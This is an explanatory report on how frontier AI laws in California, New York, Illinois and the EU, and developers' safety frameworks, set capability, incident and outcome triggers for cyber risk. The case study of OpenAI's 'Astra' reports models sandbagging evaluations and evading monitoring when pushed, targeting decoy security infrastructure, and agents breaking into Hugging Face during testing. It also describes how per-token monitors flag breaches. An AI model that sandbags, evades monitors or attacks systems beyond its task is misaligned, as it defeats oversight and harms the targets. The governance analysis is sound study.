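# Capability Triggers and Outcome Triggers for Cyber Risk in Frontier AI Law

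## What a legal trigger is and the kinds that cyber rules use

A legal trigger is a fact that, once established, makes a legal duty apply. Laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) use triggers to determine when a developer must test a model, limit access to it, publish information about it or notify the authorities. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws, and cyberattacks are among the dangers they address.

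Legislators addressing cyber risk can make a duty start when a model becomes able to break into computers without human help, when a break-in happens, or when the damage reaches a certain size. Older fields of law involve the same underlying choice. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares safety rules with tort liability, under which injured people sue for compensation, as two ways of controlling the risk of accidents. Unlike a tort claim, which requires a victim, a safety rule can bind a factory that has never hurt anyone.

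A legal trigger has four parts: a fact, a person who decides whether the fact is present, the moment of that decision, and the duty that follows. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of California's 2025 act on frontier AI, contains an example. The fact is a "critical safety incident", which the act defines. The developer decides, at least at first, whether one has occurred. The developer must then report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

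Changing one part can alter the rule substantially. If the reporting deadline ran from the day of the incident, a developer with poor monitoring could be in breach before it knew about the incident. Under the actual wording, that developer owes no report until it finds out. Members of the public can also file reports, so the state may hear of an incident that the developer has missed or classified as something else.

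### Scope tests: compute and revenue

A scope test determines who the law applies to. The usual measures are revenue and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, but developers can rebut this. A company can meet all of these tests even if its model has no notable hacking skill.

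The case for a compute trigger is that a developer can estimate compute before training begins and others can verify the figure fairly easily, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on statutory drafting. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, and even then measuring them is hard.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both approaches. It described the models of concern partly by their capabilities, including "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation against a wide range of potential targets". Until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions, the reporting duties were to use a placeholder threshold of 10^26 operations, which a company could check against its own records.

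Compute thresholds are an imperfect trigger because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as a much smaller version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. They also list disputes over what to count, such as compute used to generate synthetic training data or in runs that fail and restart. SB 53 resolves part of this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original run, but its definition does not mention synthetic data.

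A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although the original aim was to cover a handful.

Revenue is simpler to check, and a high threshold exempts start-ups. But a well-funded company with few customers could train a very capable model and still fall below the threshold. Under SB 53, such a company would not have to publish a safety framework, though it would still have to report incidents. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing the threshold on spending on AI research and development instead, with $1 billion a year as an illustrative figure.

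Ball and Ramakrishnan object to replacing proxies with a law that covers whichever models turn out to be dangerous. They argue that a developer would bring itself under such a law by discovering a dangerous capability, and so would have a reason not to look for one. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary from autumn 2024, also warned that without some filter, every new model would need expensive tests that many start-ups could not afford. It proposed using compute to select the models that developers must test, then using the test results to decide the restrictions.

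Many specialists accept at least the first half of that. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes compute as at best an initial filter. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts. The experts disagreed about the role of compute but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

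The two-stage arrangement seems sensible, but a developer within the law's scope still has a reason to avoid testing if a positive result brings burdensome duties. The filter therefore works only if the law also requires that developer to run the tests properly.

### Capability, incident and outcome triggers

A capability trigger is met when a model can do a defined task, whether or not anyone has been harmed. For cyber risk, that task is typically autonomous vulnerability exploitation. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses it. Exploitation is autonomous when the model does everything from finding the flaw to producing a working exploit without human direction.

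In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic described a model with this skill, Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning flaws previously unknown to the software's developers, nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The model also chained together several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, although it adds that the software's maintainers have since patched the OpenBSD and Linux flaws.

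The patches show that defenders use this skill too, which makes it awkward to legislate against. A maintainer must find a vulnerability before fixing it, and a working exploit is good proof that it is real, so attackers and defenders do much the same work up to that point. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) lists remediation alongside vulnerability discovery and exploit generation among the tasks at which AI has advanced, and describes the possible effect on the balance between attackers and defenders as significant and difficult to measure. A capability trigger will therefore apply equally to a model that hospitals use to secure their networks and to one that criminals use to break in. Duties to control who gets access suit this situation better than a ban. Anthropic takes this approach, and since October 2026 it has offered its advanced cyber capabilities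 to qualifying security professionals in three tiers of access.

Drafters also have to decide whether safeguards count. Executive Order 14110 disregarded them, so a model could meet the order's definition even if technical safeguards kept users from using its dangerous capabilities. Schuett and colleagues instead defined a "capability threshold" by a model's capabilities together with adequate mitigations. They used "red line" for capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the mitigations, and noted that neither definition is universally accepted.

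An incident trigger fires when a defined event happens, such as an intrusion into a company's network or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model). If legislators do not require the event to have hurt somebody, the trigger can cover near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not.

In public health, even a single case of smallpox triggers a duty to notify under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to AI in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, under the name "pre-harm triggers". They argue that a developer can see that somebody has stolen its weights but usually can't see what the thief does with them, so if a duty applies only after confirmed harm, the developer may never learn the fact that triggers it.

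An outcome trigger applies only after a defined harm has happened, such as a death or a loss above a stated sum. An incident trigger whose definition requires harm is therefore also an outcome trigger. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four kinds of reportable incident in the California, New York and Illinois laws fall into both categories.

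### Risks that a law describes by their damage

An outcome-defined risk is a possible future harm that a law describes by its size, such as the number of casualties or the dollar value of the damage. The law's duties attach to the risk, so they apply before any harm occurs. Similarly, building codes in earthquake zones require engineers to design for a tremor of a given strength before one occurs.

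SB 53 has the best-known example in AI law. It defines "catastrophic risk", in short, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Even before any harm has occurred, a large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it tests for such risks and what it does about them.

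The confusion is understandable because SB 53 also uses its definition of catastrophic risk in an outcome trigger. One kind of critical safety incident under the law is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. The billion-dollar figure therefore helps define both the risks developers are to guard against and the disasters they must report.

AI developers' terminology adds to the confusion. In the Frontier Model Forum's brief, an "outcome-based threshold" consists of an intolerable result and the scenarios in which somebody might use a model to cause it. Assessors then test whether the model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. Despite the name, all of this can happen before the model is released and before anyone is harmed.

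A law could in principle go further and cap the risk directly. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* offers a template for cybercrime: the likelihood that criminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. That likelihood is hard to estimate. Aviation regulators can set acceptable failure rates because they have long records of failures, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that frontier AI has no comparable history. Developers mostly use capabilities instead, because they can test them. SB 53 also relies on capabilities, requiring a developer's framework to explain how the developer assesses whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The statute defines the risk by its outcome, but companies translate it into capability thresholds.

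### One model at five moments

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Training ends on 1 March. On 20 March the company's testers watch the model find an unknown flaw in a file-transfer program and write a working exploit without help. The company releases the model on 2 May. On 9 June criminals use the model to enter the network of a firm that handles hospital bills, and by 30 September the firm's insurers have estimated the property damage at $40 million.

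| Moment | What happens | What starts to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Training ends | Nothing new: the company is already in scope, and duties tied to an outcome-defined risk already bind it |
| 20 March | Tests show the skill | Duties under a capability trigger |
| 2 May | Release | Duties that a law ties to release, such as publishing a report on the model |
| 9 June | Intrusion | Duties under an incident trigger, if its definition does not require harm |
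| 30 September | Insurers count the loss | Duties under an outcome trigger set at $10 million; one set at $1 billion does not fire |

The first row follows the wording of SB 53, which counts a company as a frontier developer once it begins a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold. Release, in the third row, is a separate trigger and is simple to apply because a company knows when it has put a model on sale.

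The model presumably had its skill on 1 March. The capability trigger fires on 20 March because somebody establishes then that the model has the skill. With weaker tests, the trigger could fire after the release or never. The later triggers depend on other people. The billing firm is likely to notice the intrusion before the developer does, and may not know that an AI model was involved. The loss was already growing in June, but nobody could calculate it until the insurers had finished their work.

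If the billing firm's staff had cut the intruders off within minutes, before they did any damage, the capability trigger would still have fired on 20 March. The incident trigger would have fired on 9 June if its definition covered near misses. Neither outcome trigger would have fired.

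## How a model's cyber capability is tested and a threshold declared crossed

A real determination takes more steps than the example above, in which testers concluded on 20 March that the threshold had been crossed after watching a model write an exploit. A developer chooses an attack to worry about, builds tasks that stand in for it, tries to draw out the model's best performance, scores the results, compares them with a written threshold and then decides on safeguards. The developer usually does most of this itself.

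### From a threat scenario to a score

Testing starts with a threat scenario, a concrete account of how somebody could use a model to do damage. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities and techniques, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact. Testers can then look for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers run short of skill or time and a model might help most.

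*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares several developers' scenarios and thresholds. In one of Meta's scenarios, an attacker targets a company whose network is fully patched and protected by best security practices. The model carries out the whole attack, from breaking in to stealing the company's most valuable intellectual property or holding it to ransom. It does so quickly, or for much less than criminals charge on the black market.

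Testers can't run that attack on a real company, so they use substitute tasks. Meta's proxy for this scenario is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system. These challenges cost little to run, and a computer can score them. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Other tests give the model a known vulnerability and ask for a working exploit. A cyber range, which is a simulated computer network, comes closer to a full attack because the model must carry out many steps in sequence.

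Testers then try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. If a model refuses a test request, the tester may record a failure even though the model has the skill. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers therefore use a version that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task). If OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, testers may also need to fine-tune it, as an attacker could.

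Thorough elicitation can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could test their cyber skills fully.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses a cyber range with 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in later testing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts.

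With only ten attempts, the rise from 3 successes to 6 could be luck. On standard statistical assumptions, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate between about 26% and 88%. Even the lower score matters, though, because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

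The institute also tracks how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that models can complete, and how fast that time is doubling. The trend can help a developer estimate when a future model will reach a threshold, though it cannot show where the threshold should lie. The estimate is useful because safeguards take months to build.

### The wording of the thresholds

Developers compare these results with thresholds that they wrote themselves. The table paraphrases the main ones for cyber. "Hardened" means well protected.

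| Developer and level | The threshold is met when the model | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | A skill and its effect on attackers |
| OpenAI, Critical | finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | A skill |
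| Google DeepMind, Cyber Uplift Level 1 (version 3.0) | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A result |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | can greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for instance with new chains of zero-day exploits | A skill |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | could lead to the automated compromise of a large, well-protected corporate network | A result, close to a skill |
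| Meta, Cyber 2 | could lead to reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software before defenders find and patch them | A result, close to a skill |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | could lead to widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams | A result |

Two rows need updating. Google's cyber wording comes from version 3.0 of its framework, from 2025. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) kept cyber among the domains with a critical level and introduced lower "tracked" levels for some risks, but not for cyber.

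Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, lists capability thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none for cyber capability. According to Jackson and colleagues, Anthropic describes tiers of cyber risk in a separate compliance document.

A model can meet any of these thresholds, including Meta's, before it has harmed anyone. Google's threshold is harder to test than OpenAI's Critical level. A tester can watch a model build an exploit for a hardened system, which is what OpenAI's level describes, but Google's wording refers to expected harm, which also depends on who gets access to the model and how well their targets defend themselves.

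OpenAI's thresholds, too, are meant to prevent an outcome, "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Those figures are far above the ones in SB 53. OpenAI addresses legal definitions in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

### From a score to a decision

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but a high score does not by itself put a model over a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, which weighs all the evidence, including the quality of the tests. The panel can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deeper study involving outside experts. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision, overseen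 by a board committee.

Because a model can improve between full assessments, Google sets an "alert threshold" that it expects a model to reach before the critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. If the model is far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response can include moving the alert threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

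The declaration then determines which safeguards apply. For a model at High, OpenAI requires protection against misuse before release, protection of the weights, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI also had to halt further development until it had specified a Critical standard of protection.

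Google's cyber rule is narrower because it requires measures against misuse only for external deployment, although it also expects adequate protection of the weights during development. A model that attacked somebody during internal testing would therefore cause harm before the misuse measures applied.

Competitors' behaviour can also change the outcome. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, as long as it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Google considers what other public models can already do. Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it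 does not commit to following alone.

### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

In December 2025, before it had rated any model High for cyber, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach that level, Axios reported. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model it treated as High, and it did so as a precaution. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards the company has strengthened with each launch since. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers that look for abuse, and searches past activity for attackers the other safeguards missed.

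On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that view the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. That possibility was enough for OpenAI to restrict Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthen protection of its weights and pause internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

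OpenAI also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, including inside the company. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text the model produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

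In the same post, dated 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The capability findings were only part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI had begun tightening its research environments after the Hugging Face intrusion, so the pause cannot show what a capability threshold would have achieved without an incident.

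On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed, high-severity flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra took control far more often, and using far less text, than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days that were not among the 20 flaws.

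Experts then tested Astra on real software. It built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox (the barrier meant to contain malicious code) when the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

The release decision also depended on how Astra tended to behave, not only on what it could do. OpenAI gave models very hard exploit tasks alongside decoy targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving prohibited cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Because Astra did not refuse every request, OpenAI also relies on other safeguards.

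OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but initially let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cyber work. It has since also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model that specialises in finding and exploiting flaws, as Critical and restricted it to vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

The sequence did not quite follow the 2025 framework, which OpenAI had expected to update before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when Astra was already suspected of reaching that level, the update was still to come, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted the large training run on 28 August. This may be consistent with the instruction to halt if the new controls amount to a Critical standard, but OpenAI decided both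 what that standard was and whether it had met it.

### Where the procedure breaks down

A test can miss a model's skills. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, since better scaffolding may appear after release. Jackson and colleagues write that tests often underestimate what a determined attacker can do by combining a model with existing tools. Many thresholds also don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert, although the same model might be dangerous with only one of them.

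A model may deliberately underperform in evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI did not present this as something Astra does unprompted, but evidence of the ability makes any low score from a model of this class less reliable. The 2025 framework suggests finding an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging, or else assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

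A test also becomes less useful once a model scores 100%, because it cannot distinguish a model that has just reached that level from one far beyond it. OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench temporarily solved the contamination problem, but it contained only 20 vulnerabilities, all from one piece of software. Developers will need a steady supply of new ones, because vulnerabilities become training data once somebody publishes them.

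Even a good test may not closely resemble a real attack. Companies use staff and software to detect intruders, and a failed attempt may get the attacker locked out. The 97% figure above holds only if the ten attempts are independent and nobody responds to the failures, so it could greatly overstate the danger to a well-defended network. But poorly defended networks are common, and a model can do serious damage without beating the best defences.

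The expert tests of Astra avoided part of this problem because they used real, hardened software. But the Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and the evidence that OpenAI published on 1 September came mainly from browsers and an operating system. The results from GPT-6 Cyber are more numerous but come from similar kinds of software. OpenAI reported 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. How many systems count as "many" is a matter of judgement.

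Vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant" give a developer more discretion in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework included a more measurable criterion, more than doubling productivity on key cyber tasks, but OpenAI later dropped it. Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the current wording of the High threshold vague and objects to its reliance on "automating", because models might make human attackers far more productive well before they automate an attack.

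The developer has a stake in how it interprets such words. OpenAI says its new security measures brought great cost and delays to its research, so a Critical finding is expensive. External testing is a partial check, but OpenAI's framework provides for outside evaluation of capabilities when the company thinks it is warranted and when it is "available and feasible". A review of Google's framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, similarly criticises Google's reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

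OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the threshold and delayed its work, which is some evidence against the most cynical view, that companies will never do this. It is weaker evidence that they will do so when the results are less clear, because Astra's results were hard to dismiss and a Critical rating also advertises a model's skill to customers who want it for defence.

### Estimating added risk instead

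A more basic objection is that, even with better tests, a skill threshold treats a model just below the line as safe. Jackson and colleagues also worry that developers focus on novel, high-end attacks. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding up to $500,000. The agent scanned for weak points, harvested passwords, wrote malware and drafted ransom notes. These techniques were already familiar, but with the agent the criminal needed little expertise to use them.

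*Risk thresholds* would instead limit the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on safely and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

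For cyber, a simple estimate would multiply the number of attempted attacks (N) by the share that succeed (p) and the average loss (L). The risk that a model adds is the difference between the world with it and the world without it:

added risk = N₁p₁L₁ − N₀p₀L₀

Suppose that without the model criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed and each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is $50 million. With the model they make 1,500 attempts and 2% succeed, so the expected loss is $150 million and the model adds $100 million. If defenders also use the model to patch their systems, and this brings the success rate back to 1%, the added loss falls to $25 million. The estimate of added loss therefore varies by a factor of four depending on the success rate, which is uncertain.

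A cyber range can help estimate only the success rate of attacks, and only if it resembles real targets. The number of attempts depends on how criminals react to a new tool. Losses are hard to average because one flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of companies at once. Past data are a poor guide to both attempts and losses, since victims often don't report attacks and may not know whether the attacker used AI.

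The choice of baseline is also open to dispute. Jackson and colleagues warn that if developers compare each new model with the AI systems already available, a large risk can come to look normal because it grew in small steps. OpenAI partly avoids this by asking, when it chooses which risks to track, whether the harm was already possible with tools from around 2021. A fixed baseline shows the total change more clearly, but it becomes less useful for judging what one more release would add.

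Jackson and colleagues propose handling the uncertainty with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which each link shows how the probability of one variable depends on another. Their case study is phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files. The variables could include how convincing the messages are, how many an attacker sends and how often filters stop them. Analysts can combine test results, crime data and expert opinion, then update the estimate when new evidence arrives. This method makes their assumptions visible and shows which ones affect the estimate most. It cannot supply missing data, and the paper does not propose an acceptable level of cyber risk.

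A risk threshold fixed in advance would also prevent a developer from quietly deciding after testing that a higher risk is acceptable, but the developer would still have an incentive to choose optimistic inputs that produce a low risk estimate. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* acknowledges this problem and recommends that companies define acceptable risk, use that definition to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for their decisions.

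In the example, a limit of $100 million in added losses would correspond to a success rate of 2%, if the other figures held. The developer would then have to estimate what score on a cyber range implies a 2% success rate against real companies, and set its capability threshold there. Nobody can yet make that conversion with much confidence. The paper still recommends that companies start experimenting with risk thresholds and that regulators explore them, because, it argues, regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

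## Laws that act on what a model can do

Few governments have decided how much cyber risk from AI the public should bear. Most laws that refer to dangerous capabilities let the developer set the cyber threshold. The US government has set its own threshold twice. In 2023 it published a definition but used training compute to apply it, and in 2026 it kept the second threshold classified. The laws below differ mainly in who sets the threshold and who decides whether a model has crossed it.

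### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) included the government's description of dangerous hacking ability in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model must have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), broad training data and a wide range of uses. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of the order's three examples of such tasks is automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation that enables "powerful offensive cyber operations".

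The words about easy modification cover a model that refuses to write exploits but would do so after a little retraining. The parameter floor, however, excludes small models no matter how skilled they are. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites research by the firm AISLE in which all eight models tested detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a leading discovery of Claude Mythos Preview. The smallest had 3.6 billion parameters. Detecting one flaw is much easier than attacking a network, but a model of that size that could do both would have fallen outside the definition.

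Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report their training plans for dual-use models, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws as an adversary would. Until NIST, the government's standards institute, issued guidance on such tests, companies had to report the results of any they had run on discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, so a company that had run none had no results to report.

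In practice the duty depended on training compute, with a placeholder threshold of 10^26 operations. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a lower threshold of 10^23, but there was no separate threshold for cyber. Developers therefore had to report models above 10^26 operations regardless of hacking ability, but not a model trained with 10^25 operations that met the cyber definition.

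The order made the same substitution for cloud computing. It called for rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a large model whose capabilities could serve malicious cyber activity. Until the Commerce Department determined which models those were, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster with fast networking and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of exactly that capacity would reach the threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. A cloud company can estimate how much computing a customer used from its own records, but it can't readily find out whether the customer's model could carry out a cyberattack.

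No model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, according to Maldonado, and the first to do so was Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. The reporting duty also covered models in training, so it may have reached some companies earlier. But the order provides little evidence of how well a government-written cyber definition would work, because nobody had to use the definition to decide whether the duty covered a particular model.

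### The EU's systemic-risk classification

The EU's AI Act also combines capability with compute, but its compute figure creates only a presumption, and a company or the European Commission can rely on other evidence. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that has them is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and the company that places it on the market (its "provider") takes on extra duties.

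This definition changes as the technology advances, which Maldonado presents as an advantage over a fixed number. But it depends on a model's rank rather than the danger it poses. If the best models of 2028 are far better at hacking than Mythos Preview, a new model equal to Mythos Preview would no longer match the most advanced ones, but it would be just as dangerous to a hospital with old software. The compute presumption would probably still cover such a model, unless its developer had found a way to train it with much less compute.

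Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, so a notice can arrive before training ends. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also change the compute threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with more efficient algorithms and hardware. California's law, by contrast, provides for an annual review that produces recommendations to the legislature.

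The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. To do so, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the number of users, and the results of benchmarks and other evaluations. Evaluators can consider how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use.

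None of the criteria mentions hacking. A strong result on a cyber range could support a designation, but the Commission would still have to show that the model is equivalent to the most advanced general-purpose models. That is harder to show for a model that does little except find software flaws. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has ever designated a model on capability alone, but any such decision should appear in the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires it to publish.

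After classification, Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The provider must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether or not the model has shown any skill at hacking, so the classification works much like a scope test.

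Cyber capability matters more in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, and those that don't, such as Meta, must show compliance by other means. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and cyber offence. The Code's description of cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. It includes both lowering the barriers for attackers and increasing the impact they can achieve, for example by automating vulnerability discovery and exploit generation.

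For each risk, signatories normally define "systemic risk tiers". The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, although a signatory can add other measures, such as how a model tends to behave or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so if a new model reaches a signatory's top cyber tier, the signatory has to define a higher one. This partly addresses the problem that a test stops being informative once models score 100%. A signatory commits to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

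The EU sets the test for who is covered, but the Code leaves each company to decide what score on a cyber range puts a model in a given tier. The company also makes the first judgment on whether its model has reached that tier. It must send its framework and a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, which can question both.

### State laws that enforce the developer's own threshold

California's SB 53 doesn't contain a cyber threshold either. Section 22757.12, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover the capability thresholds that the developer sets for itself, how test results lead to safeguards, and how the developer reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company.

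California law requires developers to "comply with" their own frameworks, so a capability trigger that a company writes into its framework becomes a legal duty. Suppose a developer's framework promises strict access controls for any model that can exploit hardened systems without help. If the developer's tests show that a model can do this and it releases the model without those controls, it has broken California law as well as its own policy, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty.

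Different companies can therefore have different legal duties for equally capable models. For example, Company A and Company B might each have a model that completes a cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts. If Company A's framework requires extra safeguards at 2 or more successes in 10, and Company B's requires them at 6 or more, only Company A must add safeguards before release. Both companies comply with SB 53 as long as they describe their policies honestly.

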